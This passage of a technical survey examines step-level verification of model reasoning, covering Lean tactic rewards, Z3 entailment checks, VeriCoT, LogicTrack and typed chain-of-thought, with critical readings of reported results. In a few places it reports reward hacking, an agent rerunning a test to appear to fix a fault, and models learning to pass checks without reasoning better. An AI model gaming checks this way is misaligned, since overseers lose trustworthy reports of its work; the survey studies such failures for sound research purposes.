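The first tactic commits the proof to showing x = 2. The second introduces `h1`, the claim that x − 2 = 0, which `linarith` fails to prove because x might be 3. Lean reports the error there and continues as if `h1` were true. The last two tactics correctly derive x = 2 from `h1`.

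The four outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their sample standard deviation is 0.5, so each failed proof has an outcome advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.5 = −0.5. The first token of each tactic gets the following total.

| Tactic | Lean's verdict | Tactic reward | Tactic advantage | Total with outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `left` | accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
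| `have h1` | accepted | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| `linarith` | error | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| `apply` | accepted | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| `exact` | accepted | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.85 |

All other tokens get −0.5. In the successful proof, the first token of each tactic gets 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25, and the other tokens get 1.5. The success of the whole proof therefore accounts for nearly all the signal, and Lean's verdict on a single tactic changes the total by only 0.05.

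The verdicts matter more when all four attempts fail. The outcome rewards are then equal, so the outcome advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the theorem under ordinary GRPO. With tactic rewards, the keywords before the error get −0.05 and those from the error onwards get −0.1. The model still learns only what to avoid, but the failing tactic is penalised twice as much as an accepted one.

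Placing the credit on the first token also means that the extra penalty can miss the mistake itself. In the flawed proof from the earlier sections, the mistake is the formula (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0, but the extra penalty falls on keywords such as `have` and `linarith`, which are the same in the correct proof. The tokens in the wrong formula get only the outcome advantage.

### Results

Kim and Yun compared the combined reward with each of its parts. The table shows results for STP-Lean. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, and the figures after ± are standard deviations. ProofNet is a benchmark of theorems from undergraduate textbooks.

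| Further training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |

On MiniF2F, the model trained with the combined reward scored 2.5 points above the original model (about six of the 244 test problems) and 1.3 points above the model trained with outcome reward alone (about three problems). If the errors in the two trained models' scores are independent, the standard deviation of the 1.3-point gap is about 0.7. On ProofNet, none of the training methods improved on the original model at 64 attempts. At 32 attempts, the combined reward led to a score of 18.6%, compared with 17.4% for outcome reward alone, a difference of about two of the 186 problems.

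With the second prover, the combined reward also beat outcome reward alone at 64 attempts, by 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Across both provers, both benchmarks and both numbers of attempts, it was ahead in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and tied in the other. These comparisons are not independent, since the same trained models appear in several of them. The standard deviations also seem to come from repeated sampling of one trained model, so they omit variation between training runs. The combined reward probably has a small benefit, but its size is uncertain.

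Tactic reward alone barely helped STP-Lean on MiniF2F. Kim and Yun attribute this to the lack of a global objective, but tactic reward already depends on the outcome, since every tactic in a successful proof gets a reward of 1. Another possible reason is that training applies the reward only to the first token of each tactic, so it gives no direct signal about the formulas and lemma names that follow.

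### Which parts of the method matter

Kim and Yun also changed one part of the method at a time. These are the scores for STP-Lean at 64 attempts.

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Tactic advantage on every token of the tactic | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
| Tactic advantage on the last token | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |
| No first-error rule | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
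| No subtraction of the group mean | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Same penalty for all tactics in a failed proof | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |
| Each tactic also credited with later rewards | 57.5% ± 0.2 | 18.6% ± 0.3 |

The full method scored highest in both columns. Without the first-error rule, a tactic that Lean accepts after the first error gets −0.05 instead of −0.1. Kim and Yun call the resulting drop significant, but on MiniF2F it is one point, only slightly more than the spread. Such a small change in the reward would also be unlikely to have a large effect.

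The most informative version gives every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, −0.1, so Lean's verdicts on single tactics don't affect the reward. It scored 58.7% on MiniF2F, compared with 57.9% for ordinary outcome reward. At 32 attempts it scored 57.7%, above the full method's 57.1%. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, regardless of which tactic failed. On ProofNet, equal penalties lowered the score by 0.9 points at 64 attempts and 1.0 at 32, which favours using the verdicts, but each gap is less than two problems.

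The last version in the table adds the rewards of later tactics to those of earlier ones, as reinforcement learning usually does. Kim and Yun found training less stable this way. For learned PRMs, *Stop Summation* (2025) identifies summing step rewards as the main cause of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task.

### Accepted but useless tactics

In the five-tactic proof above, the real mistake is `left`. Lean accepts this tactic, but it leaves a goal that can't be proved. The reward rule gives `left` a smaller penalty than the last two tactics, which make correct inferences from `h1`.

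Kim and Yun found the same weakness in one of their trained model's proofs. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all functions f on the integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. `omega` failed because it can't handle an unknown function. It got the full penalty, while the substitutions got the smaller one because each was valid, even though together they made no progress toward a proof.

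Successful proofs have the opposite problem, since every tactic in them gets a reward of 1 even if it was unnecessary. For example, all 30 tactics in NanoProof's proof about x² + 49 would get the full reward, although three were enough.

Training that rewards only validity can lead a prover to suggest more valid tactics but prove fewer theorems. In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) worked with another prover, ReProver, which writes one tactic at a time. They trained it on pairs of tactics, one that Lean accepted and one that it rejected, to prefer the accepted one. In the best version of this training, the share of valid tactics among the model's top eight suggestions rose from 40.8% to 44.8%, but the share of test theorems it proved fell from 52.8% to 50.9%. The researchers suspect that longer tactics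 happened to be valid more often in the training pairs, which taught the model to write tactics that were longer but not more useful.

### Counting the remaining goals

Lean also reports how many goals remain, which might serve as a measure of progress. Rajaee and colleagues used this count in a second version of their training. An invalid tactic gets a reward of 0, and a valid one gets 2 ln(1 + e^(d/2)), where d is the decrease in the number of open goals. The reward is about 1.95 for a tactic that closes one goal, 1.39 for one that leaves the number unchanged, and 0.95 for one that adds a goal.

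With this reward and GRPO, the share of valid suggestions rose to 51.0% and the share of theorems proved rose to 53.2%, 0.4 points above the original model. Both the reward and the training method changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the goal count contributed. Among theorems that ReProver had proved with a single tactic, the retrained model failed on only one. It failed more often on those that needed several tactics, as one might expect with a reward based only on each tactic's immediate result.

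The running example shows why the number of goals can mislead. Choosing `left` at the start makes the proof impossible, but it leaves one goal and so earns 1.39. The case split that the proof needs turns one goal into two and earns only 0.95.

In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried several rewards of this kind but adopted none. Their prover writes proofs and uses Lean's error messages to revise those that fail. Starting from a seven-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, they compared a plain reward for success or failure with three additions to it, using scores on MiniF2F with 32 attempts.

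| Reward | MiniF2F |
|---|---|
| No further training | 63.1% |
| Success or failure | 68.4% |
| Plus number of tactics | 69.2% |
| Plus automation level | 68.0% |
| Plus goal reduction | 67.2% |

The automation reward favours powerful tactics such as `ring` and `simp`. The goal-reduction reward is the fraction of open goals that a tactic removes, or zero if it removes none. In the correct proof of the running example, only the three `linarith` calls would earn a goal-reduction reward, while stating the factored equation, applying the zero-product rule and splitting into cases would earn none.

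The paper describes the first addition as a way to encourage shorter proofs, but its printed formula gives a higher reward to proofs with more tactics, which makes the small gain hard to interpret. Each addition changed the score by only one to three problems compared with the plain reward, and the paper reports no measure of spread for these scores.

The results also don't contradict those of Kim and Yun, because the two methods use step information differently. Leanabell-Prover-V2 gave its bonuses only for successful proofs, so they could train the model to prefer one correct proof to another. Kim and Yun's rule mainly distinguishes between tactics in failed proofs.

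### Rewarding the chance of finishing

One could instead reward a tactic by how much it changes the prover's chance of finishing the proof. In the running example, suppose a prover starts with a good tactic 60% of the time and then finishes in 80% of cases. It starts with `left` 30% of the time and with an invalid tactic the other 10%. Its chance of success at the start is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A good first tactic raises this to 0.8, for a reward of +0.32, and `left` lowers it to 0, for a reward of −0.48. The two tactics therefore get different rewards, even though Lean accepts both.

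It is hard to estimate the chance that a proof can be completed from a given step. A trainer can sample continuations from that step, as developers of process reward models (PRMs) for prose do. This works better in Lean, because a continuation that passes the final check is a correct proof and can't have reached the answer by luck. But sampling takes a lot of compute, and a goal may still be provable even if every attempt fails.

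A trained network can make the estimate with less computation. NanoProof has a critic that predicts how many more levels a branch of the proof needs. Kripner and Straka set the reward for a finished proof to minus the depth of its tree, so shallower proofs get higher rewards. The correct proof of the running example has eight tactics but a depth of five, because the two cases are separate branches. A case split adds one level to the depth, however many cases it creates. The prover discards invalid tactics during the search, so they need no separate penalty.

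A learned scorer can also judge single steps. In *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM for Lean called Leibniz. Leibniz writes a whole-number score, and their method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. Kim and Yun did not compare their method with a learned PRM because, they said, Lean did not yet have the large annotated datasets needed to train one. A learned scorer could learn that `left` is a bad choice, but its judgements can be wrong in ways that Lean's verdicts can't be.

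### Do the fixed scores approximate this chance?

Kim and Yun suggest that their fixed scores are a rough version of such a reward. They draw on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell about potentials. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the trainer adds Φ(after) − Φ(before) to the reward for each step. Over a whole attempt, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If every attempt ends at potential zero, all attempts at one theorem gain or lose the same amount, so the extra reward can't change which strategy is best.

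The fixed scores don't have this form. With a potential, the same tactic in the same state always earns the same reward, but under Kim and Yun's rule, a correct first tactic earns 1 if the rest of the proof succeeds and −0.05 if a later tactic fails.

Their argument avoids the conflict by constructing a separate potential for each attempt, setting it to zero at the end and working backwards. In the failed proof above, the tactic rewards add up to 2 × (−0.05) + 3 × (−0.1) = −0.4, so the starting potential must be 0.4. In the correct proof with eight tactics, the rewards add up to 8, so the starting potential must be −8. Both attempts start from the same state, so no single potential fits both. The same construction would work for any list of rewards, so it doesn't support these particular ones.

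The scores also differ in sign from the ideal that Kim and Yun describe, in which the potential rises with each accepted tactic, falls at the first error, and stays at zero afterwards. Accepted tactics should therefore earn positive scores, and tactics after the error should earn zero. In a failed proof, the actual scores are negative for both.

The ideal itself does not account for useless tactics. Kim and Yun calculate the chance of success after an accepted tactic by dividing the chance before it by the probability that the tactic is free of errors. In the example above, this gives 0.48 / 0.9, or about 0.53, for every accepted tactic. That is the correct average over the accepted tactics, but the chance is 0.8 after the good tactic and 0 after `left`.

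Kim and Yun call the argument a conceptual framework and do not claim that their reward is guaranteed to preserve the best strategy. The evidence for the fixed scores therefore comes from the experiments, where the exact values made little difference. Changing the larger penalty from −0.1 to −0.5 left the MiniF2F score at 59.2% and lowered the ProofNet score from 19.0% to 18.6%.

### How other recent provers use Lean's verdicts

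Several strong provers use Lean's verdict on the finished proof as their main reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that Kimina-Prover's reward depends only on whether the proof is accepted or rejected. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 first breaks hard goals into subgoals, and is rewarded for structural consistency as well as correctness.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a prover that gets a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean verifies and −1 otherwise. The prover submits one lemma at a time, reads Lean's response, and keeps the lemmas that pass for later use. It uses these intermediate verdicts as information, not as rewards. The full system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from an undergraduate competition.

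Leanabell-Prover-V2 uses Lean's error messages in a similar way. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning raised the Kimina model's MiniF2F score from 63.1% to 65.5%, while training the model to revise proofs after an error raised the score to 68.4%. The model trained to revise scored 64.7% when they counted only the first proof in each attempt, so its advantage came from revision rather than from better first proofs.

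Seed-Prover 1.5 can also catch an early `left`. A second model writes a proof sketch that divides the theorem into lemmas still to be proved. Lean checks that the lemmas together would prove the theorem. A language model then looks for false lemmas, and if it finds one, the sketch gets a reward of −1. A sketch that relied on x = 2 would pass Lean's check but fail this one if the language model noticed the problem.

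*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) extends step rewards based on Lean to agents that write software and operate a computer through typed commands. Some of the rewards depend on a language model's judgement of whether the agent has completed a stage of its plan. An agent could exploit this, for example by rerunning the same test to appear to be fixing a fault. Programs written in Lean and Python therefore check individual actions for such patterns, and these checks can only lower the reward. The stage rewards apply only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, because outcome rewards give a less stable signal in those cases. Otherwise, the outcome alone sets the reward.

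## Writing and checking single deductions with named premises

Lean lists the available assumptions at every tactic, but a checker reading prose has to work out which earlier statements each sentence depends on. Several formats therefore have the model cite the statements each step uses and draw one conclusion per step. A checker then judges the step from those statements alone. The checker may be a second call to a language model, a solver that tests entailment, or a program that compares types.

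### Natural Program

Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early format of this kind, Natural Program, in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They first tested whether a model could find mistakes in an ordinary chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. For each of six datasets, they took 50 chains that human annotators had judged valid and 50 that the annotators had found mistakes in. GPT-3.5-turbo read each chain as a whole and accepted 97% of the valid ones but rejected only 7% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy was therefore 52%, about the same as guessing.

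Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant statements distracted the model, since most of the text before a step is unrelated to it. In Natural Program, the model first copies out the facts of the problem as a numbered list. It then writes numbered steps, citing by number the fewest statements each one needs. In one example, a park has 53 maple trees and will have 64 after a day of planting. The first step cites those two facts and computes 64 − 53 = 11. The model then checks this step with only the two facts and the step as input, and answers "yes" or "no".

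| What the model reads | Valid reasoning accepted | Flawed reasoning rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and every earlier statement | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and the statements it cites | 85% | 54% | 69% |

Limiting the context to the cited statements therefore helped with both valid and flawed reasoning. The results in the last two rows also depend on a worked example in the prompt. Without it, the average for cited statements fell from 69% to 53%.

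The model rejected 84% of the flawed reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but only 6% on a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. Ling and colleagues suggest that the second task is harder to check because each step depends on all the steps before it, so citing premises removes little of the earlier text.

Better error detection did not lead to better answers. For each problem, the model wrote ten chains, and the system discarded those with a failed step and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the format without checking beat ordinary chain of thought on five of the six datasets, by 0.2 to 11.4 points. Discarding the failed chains then lowered accuracy on all six, by 0.1 to 1.0 points.

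One reason is that some discarded chains had a correct answer and a faulty step. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly computed 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the fact about April, which doesn't include 0.81. The check correctly rejected the step, so the vote lost a correct answer. But the check also rejects about 15% of valid reasoning, so some of the lost answers probably came from valid chains.

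The check can't catch a misreading of the problem. In one problem, a girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then gets more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has. The model converted the quarters into 250 pennies. The arithmetic is right if "pennies" means an amount of money, and the check missed the error.

### The running example with citations

Both versions of the proof about x² − 5x + 6 = 0 fit this format. Natural Program would also number the question and add a final step that answers it.

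| Number | Cites | Correct proof | Flawed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | given | x is a real number | x is a real number |
| 2 | given | x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | x² − 5x + 6 = 0 |
| 3 | 2 | (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 | (x − 1)(x − 6) = 0 |
| 4 | 1, 3 | x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0 | x − 1 = 0 or x − 6 = 0 |
| 5 | 4 | x = 2 or x = 3 | x = 1 or x = 6 |

The zero-product rule has no number in the table. Natural Program lets a step use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November, without citing it. This keeps the proofs short, but the judge has to decide what counts as common knowledge.

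A reliable judge would reject only step 3 of the flawed proof, but the citations show that steps 4 and 5 depend on it. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), a model adds such citations to a solution written without them, and each step is then checked under its own premises. A search through the citations finds steps that are correct in themselves but rest on a faulty premise, which the paper calls accumulation errors. In the flawed proof, step 3 would be an error and steps 4 and 5 would be accumulation errors.

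These labels carry more information than the first-error rule's. If the flawed proof went on to derive x² + 6 = 5x from statement 2, the first-error rule would mark that step wrong too, even though the links show that it doesn't depend on the mistake.

Citations limit which statements a step may use, but only indirectly limit how much it may infer from them, so a step can pass with a citation other than the correct one. For example, if step 4 of the correct proof cited statement 2 instead of statement 3, its conclusion would still follow, but the judge would have to do the factoring itself.

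### Testing entailment with a solver

Natural Program relies on a language model to judge each step. A solver can instead test whether the premises entail the conclusion if they are written in a formal language. Z3 is a widely used solver that determines whether a set of formulas, including formulas about numbers, can all be true together.

To test a deduction, a program gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true together, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, call this proof by refutation. For the flawed factoring, the input looks like this:

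```
(declare-const x Real)
(assert (= (+ (- (* x x) (* 5 x)) 6) 0))
(assert (not (= (* (- x 1) (- x 6)) 0)))
(check-sat)
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(* x x)` means x². The second line is the premise, x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and the third is the negated conclusion, (x − 1)(x − 6) ≠ 0. Z3 returns `sat` (satisfiable) because x = 2 makes both true, so the premise doesn't entail the conclusion. With (x − 2)(x − 3) in the third line, Z3 returns `unsat`, so the correct factoring passes.

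A second test gives the solver the premises and the conclusion without the negation. Together, the two tests separate four cases.

| Premises and negated conclusion | Premises and conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot all be true | Can all be true | The premises entail the conclusion |
| Can all be true | Cannot all be true | The premises contradict the conclusion |
| Can all be true | Can all be true | Neither |
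| Cannot all be true | Cannot all be true | The premises contradict one another |

The flawed factoring falls in the second row, since no number solves both equations. A step from "x = 2 or x = 3" to "x = 2" falls in the third row, because x could also be 3. A checker that runs only the first test would accept every step in the fourth row.

The solver may also return `unknown`. No algorithm can decide every question in first-order logic (the formal language with "for all" and "there exists"), and even a decidable question may take too long.

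Like Lean, Z3 checks only the formulas it receives. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write such formulas, notes that a model can get a valid result about the wrong problem by omitting a premise, reversing the entailment or introducing inconsistent assumptions.

### VeriCoT step by step

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to ordinary chains of thought, in which the model cites nothing and leaves many premises unstated. VeriCoT therefore has to find the premises as well as check the steps.

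Their main example asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The source document gives the benefit to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model reasons in four steps:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with Bob, his parent.
2. In 2023, Charlie is no older than 18.
3. Children aged 18 or under who live with a parent qualify.
4. Charlie therefore qualifies.

VeriCoT takes the steps in order and puts each through up to five stages.

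**Translation.** A language model translates the step into first-order logic, in the format Z3 reads. It reuses the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can, but step 2 needs a new function for a person's age in a given year. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT marks the step "untranslatable" and moves on.

In the **contradiction check**, Z3 tests whether the new statement contradicts those established so far. If step 4 said that Charlie did not qualify, it would fail this check.

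The entailment check uses Z3 to test whether the established statements entail the new one. Step 4 passes this check because it follows from the first three steps.

**Premise generation.** If neither test is conclusive, a language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common knowledge. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the established statements, adds the rest and repeats the entailment check. For step 2, the model proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, which here is 2023 − 2005 = 18. For step 3, it finds the rule in the document. The rule is stronger than the step because it covers everyone under 21. If the new premises still don't entail the step, VeriCoT marks it "ungrounded".

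In an optional stage, a language model judges whether the document supports each premise attributed to it and whether each common-knowledge premise is acceptable.

A chain passes if every step does. The output lists the premises, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see what it depends on.

It is easy to confuse a contradiction with a missing premise. Feng and colleagues say that if step 2 had put Charlie's age at no more than 15, VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise about birth years. But that premise only sets a maximum age of 18, and an age of 14 is consistent with both statements. The step would instead fail for lack of support. VeriCoT would also need a premise that sets a minimum age to find a contradiction.

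### What the pass rates measure

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning chains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for three datasets. ProofWriter contains small sets of invented facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about tax law. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among passed chains | Correct answers overall | Correct answers among other chains |
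|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

The second column gives what Feng and colleagues call precision, the share of accepted chains with a correct final answer. This can differ widely from the share of accepted steps that are valid, which is what the word suggests. For instance, every ProofWriter question in the test is either true or false, so a guess is right about half the time.

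VeriCoT predicted correct answers well on ProofWriter, where chains that passed were right far more often than the others. On BioASQ the difference was about four percentage points, which is only three or four answers because about 86 chains passed. On SARA the difference was four or five answers. Most of the chains that failed on these two datasets still had correct answers.

Neither figure measures how many of the failed steps were invalid. A chain can fail because a step is wrong, because the model didn't find a suitable premise, or because the step doesn't fit the formal language. Lack of support was the most common reason.

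In one ProofWriter chain, VeriCoT rejected a step because it included a false claim that its conclusion didn't need. The facts include that a mouse eats a tiger and a rabbit eats a dog. The step says that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist", which is false because the rabbit eats the dog. It then correctly applies a rule about whatever eats the tiger, and the chain's final answer was correct.

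A failed BioASQ chain had a more serious fault. It went from the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) to the conclusion that large therapeutic molecules could pass through them. VeriCoT added the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 found the contradiction.

### How an invented premise can rescue a bad step

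Nearly all the chains that passed needed generated premises. Without premise generation, the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, because most chains leave some premises unstated.

But almost any step becomes valid if the checker may add the right premise. Suppose a chain has established "x = 2 or x = 3" and the next step says "so x = 2". The established statements neither entail nor contradict this step. A language model asked for a supporting premise might propose "x is less than 2.5", which is consistent with the chain so far and makes the step follow. Z3 would then accept the step, and only the judge of premises could reject it.

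The contradiction check offers some protection against false premises. No premise that passes it could justify the flawed factoring, because Z3's built-in arithmetic is enough to show that the factoring contradicts x² − 5x + 6 = 0. In law or biology, the solver can use only what the translation contains, so far more false premises pass the check.

Feng and colleagues used the same kind of judge to measure the quality of the premises. Depending on the dataset, it rated 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the source text as supported by that text. It rated 93.0% of the common-knowledge premises as acceptable on BioASQ, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 83.9% on SARA. It also classed about a fifth of the common-knowledge premises as unnecessary. These figures depend on a language model's judgement, which the solver was meant to replace. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee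 correct premises.

The model can also learn to pass the check without reasoning better. When Claude revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's reports, the pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. In one tax-law example, the translator couldn't express the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The model deleted the remark, and the chain passed. The argument didn't need the remark, so deleting it did no harm and corrected no error.

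### Using the verdicts during writing and training

VeriCoT waits for the complete chain. LogicTrack, the system of Hu and colleagues, checks each step as the model writes it. A step has three parts: the context, the common knowledge it relies on, and the conclusion. Its score is a weighted average of two others:

score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification

Fidelity is 1 if the context comes from the given premises, the common knowledge is acceptable, and the premises are consistent. Otherwise it is 0. Verification is 1 if Z3 shows that the premises entail the conclusion, 0 if it shows that they contradict it, and a value in between if the step is undecided. If the score is too low, the model receives the error report and rewrites the step.

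This often reduced the share of steps that failed verification, but the effect on answer accuracy varied. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o-mini's share of failed steps fell from 37% to 24%, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 80%. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, Gemini 2.5's share of failed steps fell from 76% to 28%, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 79% to 78%.

An unverified step is often correct. On ProntoQA, a set of simple synthetic deductions, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the questions correctly although 64% of its original steps were unverified. GPT-4o-mini answered 90% correctly with only 15% unverified. The unverified share seems to depend heavily on how a model phrases its steps, so a trainer who treated every unverified step as an error would penalise some models for their style.

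The step records of Chen and colleagues avoid part of the translation problem, because the model writes the formal conclusions itself. A step may cite at most four earlier statements, which limits its size, and a prover checks each step separately. The reward for the whole chain is then:

- 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right
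- 0 otherwise

One failed step brings the same penalty as ten, so the model gets no direct signal about which step to fix. The researchers chose this format after a seven-billion-parameter model could not write usable Lean proofs alongside its prose. Few of its proofs compiled, and those that did relied heavily on general tactics such as `simp`.

Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT's verdicts to train Qwen2.5-7B. Training on chains that had passed, instead of randomly selected ones, raised its accuracy from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter and from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ. They then trained it to prefer passing chains to failing ones. This raised the pass rate by about four points on each dataset but changed accuracy by less than one point. FoVer instead uses a solver's verdicts as labels to train a separate verifier.

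All these rewards can go to valid steps that add nothing, since a restated premise always passes an entailment check. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore also rewards steps that add something beyond the reasoning already accepted, and penalizes contradictions.

### Typed Chain-of-Thought

A weaker check that takes less work is to examine the kinds of things a step combines. *TYPED CHAIN-OF-THOUGHT* (Perrier, 2025) bases this check on the Curry–Howard correspondence, the principle behind Lean. In this correspondence, a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has the right type. Perrier's types cover only numbers, groups of numbers and units such as dollars or counts, so they can't express a statement like "(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0", as Lean's types can.

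The model, GPT-5, writes its solution as a list of premises and arithmetic operations, each with its inputs and units. Addition takes two numbers with the same unit, for example, and returns a third. A program links the operations into a graph and computes several scores, including:

- the share of steps whose inputs satisfy the rule they use
- the share of arithmetic operations with consistent units
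- whether a path of well-typed steps leads from the premises to the answer

The relaxed gate accepts a solution if the first score is at least 0.30 and a path exists. The strict gate requires at least 0.80 on both scores, a path and consistent numbers. The model writes three solutions to each problem, and the system chooses the answer by a vote among those that pass the gate. If none passes, the system gives no answer.

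In Perrier's example of a unit error, a man spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program recorded the 60 as a count, so subtracting it from 500 dollars broke the unit rule. The final total of $940 was still correct. The relaxed gate accepts this solution and the strict gate rejects it. The program did mislabel the 60, which the problem explicitly gives in dollars.

Type checking also fails to catch many reasoning errors. In another of Perrier's examples, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 loose ones, so the total is 6 × 20 + 67 = 187. A solution that computed 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 would satisfy the same type rules, because all three numbers are counts and counts may be added. The flawed factoring would also pass, since (x − 1)(x − 6) is a number just as (x − 2)(x − 3) is.

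On 199 problems from GSM8K, accuracy was 69.8% with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict gate, compared with 19.6% for a baseline that gave only answers. Comparison with that baseline is a poor test of the types, because the baseline included no written reasoning. Ling and colleagues had already reached 87.6% on GSM8K using ordinary chain of thought with voting and a much older model.

The gates look better as filters. Among solutions that passed the relaxed gate, 87.2% had correct answers, compared with 40.9% of those that failed. For the strict gate, the figures were 91.6% and 42.4%. At least one solution passed the relaxed gate for 140 of the 199 problems, and the system's accuracy implies that it answered 139 of them correctly. Its low overall score therefore comes almost entirely from the 59 problems it left unanswered. With the strict gate, the system answered 112 problems, about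 108 of them correctly, so the extra requirements reduced coverage without making the final answers more reliable.

However, the counts in the study don't quite match. The accepted and rejected solutions total 1,200, about twice the 597 that three solutions to each of 199 problems would give.

### Which steps a proof can't do without

Entailment and type checks both test whether a step is allowed. With a fixed set of inference rules and a limited set of formulas, a program can also work out whether a step is necessary. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, call a step mandatory if it appears in every proof of the goal. Their program tests a step by forbidding it and deriving everything that the other steps allow. If the goal is not among the results, the step is mandatory.

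Their first example has the premises a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, with f as the goal. The obvious proof derives b, c, d, e and f in turn. If implications can only be used this way, all five steps are mandatory. But if the rules also allow a proof to combine a → b and b → c into a → c, the goal has 42 minimal proofs, each with five steps, and no step appears in all of them.

Whether a step is mandatory therefore depends on the rules. Adding rules can make a mandatory step avoidable, but never the reverse. In the running example, factoring is mandatory only if the rules provide no other way to solve the equation, such as the quadratic formula.

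Juran and colleagues used this test on collections of logic problems whose stated difficulty is the number of steps in one known proof. The table covers problems from two of these collections with a stated depth of five. FLD×2 is a synthetic collection designed for training.

| Collection | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 5.05 | 4.74 |
| FLD×2 | 3.08 | 2.08 |

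They also examined ProverQA, the collection Chen and colleagues used for training. The premises cited in its reference solutions are always enough to prove the conclusion, but a smaller set would also be enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. A solution can therefore pass an entailment check at every step and still contain steps that the answer doesn't need.

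Juran and colleagues then built problems in which every planned step is mandatory. Their program works backwards from the goal, avoids patterns known to allow a shortcut, and tests the finished problem. Ordinary generation rarely produces long problems of this kind. In propositional logic, only 5% of the 30-step problems it generated needed every step. Each problem built by the new program comes with a certificate that lists a proof and its mandatory steps. A checker that shares no code with the generator confirmed all 540 certificates in a test and detected every deliberate change that made a certificate invalid.

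Training on problems with more mandatory steps made little difference by itself. The researchers compared two sets of examples with the same average planned depth of 5.8 steps. Examples in the first set had 2.5 mandatory steps on average, and those in the second had 5.8. The model trained on the second set seemed better at first, but most of its advantage disappeared once the researchers balanced the number of negated conclusions, which had given away some of the answers. After that, the models' accuracy at telling true conclusions from false ones didn't clearly differ on any of eight tests.

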